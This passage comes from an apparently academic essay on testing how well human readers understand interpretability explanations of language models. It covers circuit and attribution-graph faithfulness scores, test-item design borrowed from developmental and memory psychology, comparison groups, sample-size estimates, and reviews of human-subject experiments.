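|circuit's average margin without *K* − model's average margin without *K*|

is small. For example, suppose that a model contains two identical mechanisms, either of which can do the task alone. A circuit with just one of them is perfectly faithful. If *K* is that whole mechanism, however, the circuit has nothing left, whereas the model still succeeds.

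There are far too many sets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues sampled them. The difference was small when they removed random sets or an entire class of heads. But when they searched for the worst sets, they found differences of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's original margin. An examiner could reasonably ask readers about removing the S-Inhibition Heads as a group. Questions about an arbitrary mixture of heads are riskier, because the circuit's answer may be far from the model's.

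Later researchers often use a simpler test. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) follows earlier work in removing the whole circuit and measuring how much worse the rest of the model performs, because sampling too few sets can give unreliable results. This test can reveal a second mechanism outside the circuit, but it doesn't measure what happens when only one part is missing.

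### Scores for attribution graphs

Attribution graphs have a different completeness score, which depends on their error nodes, the stand-ins for whatever the substitute model fails to reproduce. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines the two standard scores:

- completeness = the share of each node's incoming influence that does not come from error nodes, averaged over nodes, with more weight for those that affect the output more
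- replacement = the share of influence along whole paths, from the prompt to the output, that passes through no error node

Ameisen and colleagues built a graph of the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which their 18-layer model completes with "telephone". The graph's completeness score was 0.80 and its replacement score was 0.61. The replacement score is lower because an error anywhere on a path disqualifies the whole path. If 80 percent of the influence survived each step, 64 percent would survive two steps and 41 percent would survive four. A second graph of the same prompt used a separate substitute for each layer, which tends to produce longer paths. Its completeness score was nearly the same, at 0.78, but its replacement score was only 0.37.

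These scores are for one prompt, and other systems score higher. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for building such graphs, reports completeness of about 0.95 and replacement of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. But a higher score can come from a larger graph. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, the substitute that reproduced the MLPs least accurately ranked second of four on replacement because it had more active features and therefore more paths.

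Pruning lowers completeness because the removed nodes count as errors. For the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG", the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70. Keeping 236 nodes raised completeness to 0.87, but few readers could study that many. The reader usually sees an even simpler diagram of grouped features. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes versions of both scores that credit only the grouped features. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs, provides these versions, which come closer to measuring the diagram the reader sees.

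#### Why shares of influence are not matching answers

A completeness of 0.80 does not mean that the graph predicts the right output 80 percent of the time. The calculation typically ignores whether an influence raises or lowers the output's logit. Suppose a graph's features push towards "Mary" with a strength of 45 and towards "John" with 35, and its error nodes push towards "John" with 20. The features account for 80 percent of the total influence and favour "Mary" by 10, but the model favours "John" by 10.

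A graph shows the model's output on its own prompt, so a reader has nothing to predict there. In a comprehension test, readers predict the model's output on other prompts. Neither score covers those prompts, and different features may be active on them.

The graphs do contain information about the model. Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time on 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The influence the graph assigned between two features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) builds graphs with one set of features for each turn of a conversation. Small changes to a feature almost always moved later ones in the predicted direction, but the experiment tested only the strongest connections.

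This evidence supports conclusions about matters such as which of two features affects a third more. It gives weaker support to conclusions about the final output. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the substitute and in the model, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the broader point that such a graph directly explains the substitute, and explains the original model only if the substitute is faithful to it.

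#### Missing attention

An attribution graph can also omit the main step without getting a lower score. These graphs leave out the reasons for the model's attention patterns, and the scores don't count this omission because error nodes represent only what the substitute gets wrong about the MLPs.

Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" in the output comes from "Sally" in the prompt, but not that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. A reader could not tell from the graph what the model would write if the prompt mentioned both an Aunt Sally and an Uncle Bob.

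IOI would have the same problem, since the S-Inhibition Heads work by redirecting attention. A graph with fixed attention could show the model copying "Mary" to the output but not why it copied that name instead of "John". The problem also affected a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

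Newer methods fill part of this gap. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through pairs of interacting features and adds this information to the graphs. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs of the model Qwen3-1.7B that include attention, using an extension by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. A test based on an older graph should avoid items that depend on attention patterns, or count them as not covered by the graph.

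### What an examiner should measure instead

The examiner should compare the explanation's answer with the model's on every test item. Because the items are fixed, this gives *f* exactly, without estimating it from another sample. Reporting *f* separately for items the model got right and items it got wrong, as Zhang and colleagues recommend for circuits, shows whether a high *f* comes only from items a reader could answer with common sense.

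Agreement rates from other studies are a poor guide, even when they count matching answers. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a substitute for a model with 0.6 billion parameters had the same top token as the original 98.7 percent of the time. Ameisen and colleagues found 50 percent agreement for their 18-layer model, but they included only tokens that the model predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. Some of the difference may therefore come from the prompts. Their figure also doesn't measure how often the substitute agrees with the model when the model is wrong.

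The comparison should also use the same kind of question that readers answer. If readers choose between two names, the examiner should compare choices of name. If they estimate how strongly the model prefers one name, she should compare margins, and Miller and colleagues' results on single sentences are directly relevant. If they predict the effect of removing the Name Movers, she has to remove those heads from the full model and record what it does, because agreement on ordinary sentences would not have revealed the backups.

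A value of *f* measured on one set of sentences may not hold for others. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit can compute a very different function from the model and happen to match it on a particular input. This does no harm when the examiner scores readers on that input, but she can't assume the circuit will match the model on new sentences.

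## Which test items and comparison groups separate the two errors?

The correction formulas require an accurate value of *f*, a long test, and an assumption about how much the reader's errors overlap with the explanation's. An examiner can avoid most of these requirements by choosing items on which different ways of answering produce different answers, and by giving some readers a different explanation or none.

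Divergent items can distinguish a reader who follows the explanation from one who knows the model. If a divergent item has two options, these readers give opposite answers. They give the same answer to every agreed item, so no number of agreed items would tell them apart. Readers can also use other strategies, and psychologists who study children's reasoning have worked out how to choose items that distinguish among several.

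### Problems that reveal a child's rule

In 1976 the psychologist Robert Siegler used a balance scale to study how children reason. The child sees weights at various distances from the centre and predicts which side will go down, or whether the scale will balance. The correct method is to multiply weight by distance on each side and compare the products. Siegler proposed that children use one of four rules, and chose problem types on which these rules give different answers.

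*The Balance-Scale Task Revisited* (Hofman, Visser and colleagues, 2015) lists the percentage of correct answers that each rule should produce. Three of the problem types are below. In a conflict problem, one side has more weight and the other has its weight farther out.

| Problem | Considers only weight | Considers distance only if weights are equal | Considers both, guesses in a conflict | Multiplies |
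|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, different distances | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Conflict, heavier side falls | 100 | 100 | 33 | 100 |
| Conflict, farther side falls | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |

On the second type of item, a child who ignores distance does better than a child who knows that it matters but has to guess. Siegler therefore relied on each child's pattern of answers rather than the total score. He chose the rule whose predictions matched that pattern most closely, allowing some deviation.

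This method can miss rules the researcher did not think of. For example, some children add weight and distance instead of multiplying them. If two weights at distance 3 face four weights at distance 1, adding gives 5 on both sides, which predicts balance, but multiplying gives 6 against 4, so the side with two weights goes down. Later researchers could detect the addition rule because it gives the right answer on some conflict problems and the wrong answer on others, like this one.

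*A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition* (Schapiro and McClelland, 2009) questions whether children have distinct rules at all. Children are more likely to answer as a more advanced rule predicts when the two sides differ greatly, which suggests that their sensitivity to distance grows gradually. Other researchers reply that this happens only with extreme differences. Similarly, readers of a circuit description might apply it when the repeated name is conspicuous but fail to do so when a long sentence separates the name's two occurrences. An examiner can check for this by varying sentence length within each type of item.

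### Answer patterns for the running example

For the IOI procedure, four sentences are enough to give five kinds of reader different patterns of answers:

| Sentence | Follows the procedure | Has it backwards | Uses common sense | Thinks the model copies the first name | Knows GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | John | Mary | Mary | Mary |
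| John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | John | Mary | John | Mary |
| Sara and Courtney went to the hospital, Courtney gave a bone to | Sara | Courtney | Sara | Sara | Courtney |
| John and Mary went to the store. Mary was thirsty, so he gave a drink to | John | Mary | Mary | John | Found by running the model |

The third sentence, from Zhang and colleagues, is divergent, so a reader who follows the procedure answers it differently from one who knows the model. A reader who has the procedure backwards gives the same answer as an expert on GPT-2 small, but her answers to the first two sentences reveal the mistake.

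Unlike the first three sentences, the fourth, which is invented, separates the procedure from common sense. "John" occurs once and "Mary" twice, so the procedure, applied literally, gives "John", although any English speaker would expect Mary to get the drink. An item is counterintuitive when the explanation's answer differs from the common-sense answer, as it does here. Wang and colleagues did not write their description for sentences like this, so the examiner should tell readers to apply the procedure literally and use the item only to test reading. Silent items also help, because common sense gives an answer where the procedure gives none.

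A few well-chosen items can show which method a reader uses. Suppose readers slip on one item in ten, whatever their method, and a reader gives the explanation's answer on the first five of six counterintuitive items and the common-sense answer on the sixth. The probability of this pattern is 0.9⁵ × 0.1 = 0.059 if she follows the explanation's procedure and 0.1⁵ × 0.9 = 0.000009 if she uses common sense, so it is 6,561 times as likely if she follows the procedure. On six agreed items, where both methods imply "Mary", the two probabilities would be equal.

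Siegler's matching had no such model of slips. Hofman and colleagues use latent class analysis, which uses everyone's answers to estimate the share of people in each group and how likely each group is to give each answer. An examiner could use it to look for misreadings she had not anticipated. The estimates are imprecise for groups of about 20 people, so a rare misreading would be hard to characterise.

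### Setting the text against intuition

The psychologist Larry Jacoby faced a similar problem with memory tests. People may recognise a word because they recollect studying it or because it feels familiar, and in an ordinary test they call it "old" either way. His process dissociation procedure, published in 1991, compares a condition in which the two influences lead to the same answer with one in which they lead to opposite answers.

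*Recognition memory in amnestic-mild cognitive impairment* describes a simple version. People study words in red or green, and must then call a word "old" only if it was, say, green. Recollection and familiarity both favour "old" for green words, but for red words only familiarity does, because someone who recollects the colour will answer "new". If *R* is the probability of recollection, *F* is the probability that a word feels familiar, and the two are independent, then people call green words "old" with probability *R* + *F*(1 − *R*) and red words "old" with probability *F*(1 − *R*). Subtracting the red probability from the green one gives *R*, and dividing the red probability by 1 − *R* gives *F*.

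An examiner can use the same calculation to estimate how often readers' answers come from the text. Suppose readers study the false explanation that GPT-2 small copies the first name, and the examiner asks what the explanation implies. Common sense favours "Mary" on every item, but the text favours "Mary" when Mary comes first and "John" when John comes first. If readers answer "Mary" on 95 percent of the items where Mary comes first and 25 percent of the items where John comes first, then 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, or 70 percent, of their answers came from the text. On the other 30 percent, they chose "Mary" with probability 0.25 / 0.30 = 0.83.

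This assumes that readers use the text equally often in both conditions, but a strange answer may lead them to reread it. Balota (2026), in *Attention, memory and consciousness*, recounts a long dispute over Jacoby's assumption that recollection and familiarity are independent. Curran and Hintzman found that estimates of the two were correlated, and Jacoby and Shrout replied that averaging over items or people can create such correlations.

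An examiner can check the calculation by changing something that should affect only one of the two influences. When Jacoby divided people's attention, the estimates of recollection fell and those of familiarity hardly changed. Similarly, giving readers less time to study an explanation should make them use the text less often without changing what they answer when they don't use it. If both estimates change, the examiner should doubt the calculation.

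### Divergent items and model errors

Some divergent items are ones where the model is right and the explanation is wrong, though divergent items are easy to confuse with the model's errors. For example, if the explanation is that the model copies the first name, any ordinary sentence that begins with the repeated name is divergent when the model answers correctly.

The two categories also differ for the published IOI circuit. The circuit and the model would disagree on about 1,250 of 100,000 sentences, based on the agreement rates that Zhang and colleagues report with averages as replacement values. The model is wrong on about 750 of these and right on the other 500. Both choose the wrong name on about 130 more sentences, which are model errors but not divergent items. An examiner who collected only the model's errors would miss two-fifths of the circuit's divergent items.

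For the three-step description, the two categories contain the same ordinary IOI sentences, because the description always gives the right name. The categories can differ on tasks with more possible answers. If the explanation and the model give different wrong answers, the item is divergent even though both are wrong.

### Over-sampling rare items

GPT-2 small errs on only 0.88 percent of Zhang and colleagues' sentences, so a random test of 100 sentences would give readers of the description about one divergent item, and 41 percent of such tests would give them none. The examiner therefore has to oversample divergent items and then reweight the results. Zhang and colleagues did this to evaluate circuits. They kept every error but only about a tenth of the other sentences, so each non-error sentence they kept had to count about 9.9 times.

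Suppose a reader takes a test with 50 agreed and 50 divergent items:

| | Agreed items | Divergent items | Raw score | Reweighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the explanation's answer | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 85% | 89.9% |
| Gives the model's answer | 45 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 55% | 89.4% |

The reweighted score on the model key is 0.9912 × 0.90 + 0.0088 × 0.20 = 0.894. This estimates how often she would predict GPT-2 small correctly on sentences drawn at random from the same pool. Zhang and colleagues built that pool from 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects, so the rate in ordinary English may differ.

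The reweighted score depends almost entirely on the 50 agreed items and has a margin of error of about 8 points. Adding divergent items would barely reduce that margin, but it would show more precisely what she does when the explanation fails.

Agreed and divergent items should otherwise be as similar as possible, since a reader might do worse on divergent items just because they are longer. The examiner could replace "bone" in the Courtney sentence with other objects until GPT-2 small prefers "Sara". The procedure gives "Sara" for both versions, so a reader who changes her answer is either careless or using something other than the procedure.

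Over-sampling can also change how people answer. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of a printed word, which is harder when the word names another colour. Lindsay and Jacoby applied process dissociation to this task, and Balota reports that the estimated influence of the word was 0.56 when most words matched their colours but 0.30 when most did not. Readers who see many counterintuitive items may similarly learn to ignore common sense. The examiner can check for this by comparing early answers with later ones. The examiner should also give no feedback during the test, because it would show readers where the explanation fails.

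### Comparison groups

#### No explanation

A group that receives no explanation shows what readers already know. For example, in 2006 Keenan and Betjemann gave people the questions from the Gray Oral Reading Test without the passages, and they did better than chance on 56 of the 65. Children with reading disorders did worse than other children on questions that required the passage, but just as well on questions that people could answer without it, so those questions did not detect the difference that the test was meant to find.

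*"Passageless" Administration of the Nelson–Denny Reading Comprehension Test* (Ready, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2013) found the same problem in a test for adults. Without the passages, undergraduates answered about 17 of 38 questions correctly, compared with about 8 expected from guessing. Those with high verbal comprehension scores got 18 or 19 right, and those with average or lower scores got 13 or 14. Subtracting the same baseline from everyone's score would therefore favour people with more background knowledge.

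A test can still measure reading when some answers are guessable. Lee, Godwin and Drieghe note that students in an earlier study got only 44 to 47 percent right without the passages, so reading them could still raise scores a lot. The IOI test leaves much less room for improvement, because people with no explanation would get almost every ordinary sentence right. PAR, a distributor of the Gray test, says that open-ended questions make the fifth edition depend on the passages. Open-ended questions would not help with the IOI test, since people would still write "Mary" without the explanation. The examiner needs counterintuitive sentences or a different explanation.

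#### The explanation without its key step

Readers in this group might learn only that the model finds the names and outputs one of them. They get the same introduction and vocabulary as the main group, so a difference between the groups is due to the missing step, not general information about the task. On ordinary sentences, readers will probably fill the gap with common sense. The comparison should therefore use counterintuitive items, where the common-sense answer is wrong according to the full explanation's answer key.

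#### A deliberately altered explanation

This group studies an altered text describing the reversed procedure suggested earlier for checking reference readers, in which the model outputs the name that occurs twice. Under this procedure, ordinary sentences have counterintuitive answers, so the examiner doesn't need unusual ones. If 97 percent of answers are "Mary" with the original text and 22 percent are with the altered text, changing the text lowered the share by 75 points.

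The examiner should ask what the explanation implies and mark each group's answers against the explanation that group read. Baer and colleagues describe three earlier experiments that gave people deliberately wrong explanations and measured how well they performed a task with an AI's help. Performance fell, but this could reflect changes in trust as well as in understanding. Those tasks also let people notice the errors. Baer and colleagues instead used artificial curves that participants knew nothing about, which isn't possible with English sentences. After the test, the examiner should tell the group that read the false explanation that it was false.

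#### Readers trained to mastery

The last group practises on the explanation key, with feedback, until they can apply the explanation reliably, then predicts the model's outputs. If their reading accuracy is close to 1, the explanation causes almost all their mismatches with the model. For example, if ordinary readers match the model on 68 percent of items and trained readers on 80 percent, about 12 points of the ordinary readers' shortfall come from reading and 20 from the explanation.

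The feedback must give the answer that follows from the explanation. Baer and colleagues' participants completed 20 practice trials that showed the AI's actual classification, which suits a study of how well people learn to predict an AI. Here, the same feedback would teach readers about the model directly, including where the explanation fails.

The standard for mastery has to be strict. A reader with *u* = 0.9 has a 39 percent chance of getting at least 19 of 20 items right, but only a 4 percent chance of getting 30 out of 30. If she can keep trying, she will eventually pass by luck, so the final check should be a single block of new items.

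The practice items should also require the whole rule. In *Learning to Understand the Balance Beam*, Hardiman, Pollatsek and Well (1986) asked 22 university students to work out the balance rule from a series of problems. All of them realised early that weight and distance both mattered, but they used various shortcuts before they found the exact rule. Similarly, IOI readers may know that repetition matters without knowing which name to discard.

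Some people will fail the mastery check. If the examiner drops them, the trained group may do better simply because its remaining readers are more able. She can avoid this by giving everyone the model test before and after training, with new items each time, and comparing the two scores of those who passed the check.

### Telling carelessness from misunderstanding

Parallel items have the same structure but different names, places and objects. They help because readers usually repeat a misunderstanding but make careless errors inconsistently. Suppose two readers each have *u* = 0.8. One always misapplies the procedure to a particular type of sentence that makes up a fifth of the test, so her answers to parallel items will both be right or both be wrong. The other reader understands everything but slips at random on a fifth of the items, so one answer in a pair will be right and the other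 wrong 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8).

The examiner can also estimate the slip rate from how often paired answers disagree. If a reader slips with probability *s*, the two answers disagree with probability 2*s*(1 − *s*), so disagreement on 18 percent of pairs implies *s* = 0.1. Guessing produces disagreement on half the pairs. Parallel items are more useful than exact repeats because readers may remember their first answer to a repeated item. For the same reason, the two items in each pair should be far apart in the test.

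### How many items and readers?

To estimate one reader's *u* to within five percentage points with 95 percent confidence, the examiner needs about 1,537 × *u*(1 − *u*) items, which is 246 if *u* is 0.8. With only the model key and *f* = 0.8, the examiner would need about 930. Either test is too long for most people, so a five-point margin is realistic only for the average of a group.

For a group, the examiner has to allow for differences between readers as well as chance variation in each reader's answers. If σ is the standard deviation of readers' true accuracy, *v* is the average of *u*(1 − *u*) and each reader answers *m* items, the number of readers needed is roughly

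*N* = 1,537 × (σ² + *v*/*m*)

If average accuracy is 0.8 and σ is 0.15, then *v* is 0.1375, and the formula gives these numbers:

| Items per reader | Readers needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 55 |
| 20 | about 45 |
| 40 | about 40 |
| No limit | about 35 |

Once a test has 20 items, recruiting a few more readers is usually easier than adding items. Estimating the difference between two groups to within five points takes twice as many readers per group as estimating one group's score that precisely, or about 90 per group with 20 items.

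These figures assume that each reader gets a different random selection of items from a large pool. If everyone answers the same 20 items, an unusually easy or hard selection affects every reader's score, and adding readers doesn't cancel it out. If item difficulty has a standard deviation of 10 points, the number of readers needed rises from 45 to about 190.

### A protocol for one circuit explanation

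For the IOI description, an examiner could proceed as follows:

1. Write the exact text that readers will study and state which sentences it covers. Prepare one version without the key step and one with the rule reversed, keeping the length and wording as similar as possible.
2. Generate about 100,000 ordinary sentences, plus smaller sets of counterintuitive and silent ones. Write a program for each version of the text and record its answers before running the model.
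3. List the likely misreadings and the common-sense answer, and record what each would produce. Add new types of sentence if two methods of answering still give the same pattern.
4. Run GPT-2 small on every sentence. Sort the ordinary sentences into agreed and divergent items, and record the natural share of each.
5. For each reader, draw 20 agreed, 20 divergent and 20 counterintuitive items at random, and add a few silent ones. Include parallel pairs within each type, and mix the types together.
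6. Assign readers at random to the full explanation, no explanation, the version without the key step, the reversed version, or training to mastery. Recruit about 45 per group to estimate each average within five points, or about 90 to estimate differences that precisely.
7. On ordinary sentences, ask first what the explanation implies and then what GPT-2 small will prefer. On counterintuitive and silent sentences, ask only the first question and allow "no answer follows". Ask the group without an explanation only about the model. Give no feedback.
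8. Mark each answer against the key that fits its question. Report agreed and divergent items separately, then reweight them to their natural shares.
9. Check whether reversing the text reversed readers' answers. If it did not, a high score with the original text is not evidence that they read it. If it did, use the counterintuitive items and parallel pairs to distinguish misreading, common sense and carelessness.
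10. Compare trained readers' predictions of the model before and after training. Attribute the improvement to better reading, and the remaining mismatches to the explanation, as long as these readers still score close to 100 percent on the explanation key.

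## What have experiments with human readers found?

An experimenter who can't measure both reading accuracy (*u*) and item agreement (*f*) can still control the explanation. If the explanation is true by construction, wrong predictions come from the reader. If the experimenter makes it wrong by a known amount and changes nothing else, any change in scores comes from the explanation. Several experiments have used these designs. Others tested real, imperfect explanations and marked answers only against the model, so their low scores are harder to interpret.

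### Heatmaps that were wrong by a known amount

Baer and colleagues asked 200 people to predict whether an AI would put a jagged curve in Class A or Class B. The researchers generated each curve as a random walk of 200 points, added a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B) across 30 consecutive points, and used that class in place of a real AI's output. The random walk had peaks and valleys of similar size, so the added one was hard to spot by eye. A heatmap over the curve marked where to look.

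The experiment had four groups of about 50 people, one for each level of overlap between the highlighted region and the true one: 100, 85, 70 and 55 percent. The researchers shifted the region left or right at random but did not change how the heatmaps looked. Participants made 20 predictions with feedback, then 20 test predictions without it. The heatmap was visible in both phases.

| Overlap | Mean prediction accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right rule |
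|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The researchers treated a drop of 0.10, or two more errors in 20 predictions, as large enough to matter. For each comparison, they tested whether accuracy had dropped at all and whether they could rule out a drop that large.

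Accuracy was clearly lower at 70 and 55 percent overlap than at 100 percent, and lower at 70 than at 85. The researchers detected no drop from 70 to 55 percent and could rule out a drop of 0.10. The comparison between 100 and 85 percent was inconclusive, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in accuracy ran from a loss of 0.148 to a gain of 0.017. Shifting the heatmap by 15 percent might therefore have no effect on a reader's accuracy, or it might lead to about three more wrong answers in 20.

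Baer and colleagues infer a threshold between 100 and 70 percent, below which further errors in the heatmap make little difference. But the 70 percent group was already close to guessing, so accuracy had little room to fall further. Because every group had a heatmap, the experiment can't show whether the shifted heatmaps were merely useless or drew attention away from the right place.

#### The shortfall with a correct heatmap

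With full overlap, the heatmap pointed to the right place on every curve, so a false explanation can't account for the gap between 0.690 and 1. Some curves may have been ambiguous, because the random walk can partly hide a peak or valley, but this probably explains less than half of the gap. Of the 51 participants, 23 scored 0.8 or higher. If the other 28 averaged between 0.50 and 0.55, those 23 averaged about 0.9, which would be impossible if many curves were ambiguous. Most of the gap therefore came from people who never worked out how to use the heatmap.

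The participants did not necessarily misread the heatmap. It showed where to look but not what to look for, so they had to learn from the feedback that a peak meant A and a valley meant B. The explanation was incomplete rather than wrong. In *Too much, too little, or just right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) had varied completeness and correctness separately in a qualitative study of a recommendation system. According to the summary in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, completeness was important for building an accurate mental model of the system.

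Only 14 of the 51 people with a fully correct heatmap could name the rule, and 12 of those 14 scored at least 0.8. Another 11 people scored that well but named a wrong feature or none. They may have learned to respond to the shape under the highlighting without being able to describe it.

The counts for the shifted heatmaps are harder to interpret because Baer and colleagues compared each description with the true rule, not with what the heatmap showed. If a heatmap lay partly over ordinary random walk and a participant accurately reported a trend there, the coders marked the description incorrect. The low counts at 70 and 55 percent therefore don't distinguish participants who misread the heatmap from those who accurately read a misleading one.

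People in these groups often believed they understood how the AI worked. In the 70 percent group, 40 percent agreed that they did, as did 37 percent of the 55 percent group, compared with 59 percent of those with a correct heatmap.

#### Why overlap is not item agreement

Overlap and *f* measure different things. The 70 percent overlap means that the highlighted region covered about 21 of the 30 relevant points on every curve, whereas *f* = 0.70 would mean that the heatmap implied the right class on 70 percent of the curves. A reader who knew the rule might recognise most peaks from 21 points, which would put *f* close to 1, but on other curves a neighbouring bump in the random walk might mislead them.

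The choice of *f* affects how much of the error is attributed to the readers. With *f* = 0.70, the correction for independent errors gives *u* = 0.61 for this group, and with *f* = 0.95 it gives 0.55. To find the real value of *f*, the researchers could write a program that looks for a peak or valley inside each highlighted region and compare its answers with the AI's.

### Explanations that were true by construction

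In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, the study with invented aliens, participants worked from if-then rules. A rule might be that an alien wants dairy or vegetables when it is grumpy and the weather is rainy. The rules always gave the correct answer, so *f* was 1.

The researchers ran six experiments with 900 people recruited online. They varied the number of rules, the length of each rule, the number of newly defined concepts and how often conditions recurred. None of these had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Each new concept added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, and each extra line added about one second. Recurring conditions had no clear effect on speed. The researchers asked participants to put accuracy before speed, so participants probably took longer instead of making more mistakes. In pilot studies, time pressure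 greatly reduced accuracy. A strict time limit on a comprehension test could therefore cause errors on long explanations that look like misunderstanding.

The type of question did affect accuracy. Some questions asked for a recommendation that would satisfy the alien. Counterfactual questions asked whether changing one fact about the alien would change its satisfaction with a given recommendation. Participants did worse on the counterfactual questions in all six experiments, although in one the difference was small. In the two experiments on explanation size, the odds of a correct answer to a counterfactual question were about a quarter of the odds for a recommendation in one and about a fifth in the other. Guessing can't explain this, because a guess was more likely to be right on the counterfactual questions, which had only two possible answers, than on the recommendations, which had many.

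These figures cover only 367 of the 900 participants, because the researchers excluded the rest, mainly for failing the practice questions. The remaining errors are therefore more likely to have been slips or difficulties with particular questions, but the figures are little help in estimating how many people would misunderstand such rules at first.

#### When the explanation is the model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) showed people a linear regression that predicted New York apartment prices from either two features or eight. Some participants saw the model's coefficients, and others saw only the apartment's features and the model's predictions. After ten practice apartments, everyone estimated what the model would predict for new ones.

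The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. Anyone who could see the coefficients could have calculated the answer, but people who saw all eight made the largest errors, larger even than those of people who saw no coefficients. People who saw a two-feature model made the smallest errors. A second experiment with 750 new participants gave the same results.

People can therefore predict a model less accurately with a true and complete explanation than with examples alone. If adding an explanation lowers accuracy, an examiner can't conclude that the explanation is false. Similarly, people in the lens model studies weighted cues less accurately when there were more of them. However, some participants may have understood the eight-feature model but been unwilling to do the arithmetic for a flat payment of $2.50.

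Visible coefficients also made people less likely to correct a mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who saw the coefficients stayed closer to this price than those who did not. In a later experiment, the difference nearly disappeared when the researchers added a note that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the amount of detail had kept people from noticing this. People overseeing a model may need such warnings as well as a description of how it works.

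### Rules that people had to find for themselves

In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed each of 1,250 participants political social media posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without explaining the algorithm. After practice questions with feedback, participants predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher.

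The researchers expected people to succeed only with algorithms that had three properties:

- available = the idea behind the ranking comes readily to mind
- compact = people can treat it as a single idea
- aligned = the algorithm applies the idea as the person would

Participants averaged 85 percent accuracy when the algorithm had all three properties and 54 percent when it lacked at least one. Guessing would give 50 percent. Even the hardest algorithm with all three properties averaged 79.6 percent, while the easiest of the others averaged 61.6 percent. People could predict a machine-learning model that scored posts for toxicity but not a simple ranking by the proportion of commas in the punctuation, so computational complexity was not the obstacle.

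Some errors were unavoidable because several algorithms included random noise. But participants' own descriptions of the rule suggest that most of the difficulty lay in finding it. People whose description fully matched the algorithm predicted 97.5 percent of the rankings correctly, compared with 55 percent for those whose description was completely wrong. People who found the rule may also have been more careful, and nearly all of them had an algorithm with the three properties, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of knowing the rule. Still, it suggests that stating a simple rule outright would prevent many of the errors people make when they have to infer it.

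Participants could also score well with a wrong rule. About 8 percent of them got at least 80 percent right with a description that matched the algorithm poorly or not at all. When the algorithm ranked posts by likes, ranking them by replies, retweets or views gave the same answer on every pair. One participant put shorter posts first and scored 87 percent, although the algorithm used a ratio of likes, retweets and views. Popowski and colleagues could have distinguished these rules by adding pairs that the rules ranked differently, such as a pair in which one post had more likes but fewer views than the other.

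### Imperfect explanations marked only against the model

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation, including LIME, anchors, and prototypes, which show a similar example from the training data. The explanations were for models that classified film reviews and predicted people's incomes. The participants, 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, predicted each model's outputs before and after seeing explanations. Each model was wrong on half of the test items, so knowing the true answer did not help participants predict its output.

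LIME raised accuracy by 11 points on the income data, and prototypes raised it by 9.5 points on counterfactual questions. The other 18 comparisons showed no clear change, with margins of error of roughly 8 to 13 points. Among 20 comparisons at the usual 5 percent level, about one would look significant by chance, so the two gains are tentative. Because the margins were wide, the other explanations may also have helped by amounts too small for the study to detect.

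In one of their examples, an answer marked wrong against the model key may reflect a flaw in the explanation rather than a reader's mistake. The model rated a review that began "A bittersweet film" as positive, but switched to negative when the researchers changed "bittersweet" to "teary" and replaced two other words. The anchor for the original review had one condition, the presence of "bittersweet", so it did not apply to the new version. LIME gave the changed words very small weights, which implied that the review would still be positive. After seeing explanations, participants gave only 7 correct answers out of 13.

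The anchor explanation gave no prediction for this item, so its readers could only guess. The LIME explanation implied "positive", which was not the model's prediction, so a reader who followed it correctly was marked wrong. The published score counts both as failures to predict the model.

Forgetting may have caused other errors. In the forward simulation test, participants studied 16 explained examples but could not look back at them while predicting, and some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned.

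When explanations are in words, it is also unclear whether a wrong prediction is due to the reader or to a gap in the explanation. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to altered versions of questions it had already answered. Seeing GPT-4's explanation of its original answer raised their accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.634, but raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some explanations did not cover the condition that had changed. Others contained a persuasive detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's new answer, and some readers dropped a correct prediction because of it. The study did not count how often each of these happened.

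#### Comparing usefulness with faithfulness scores

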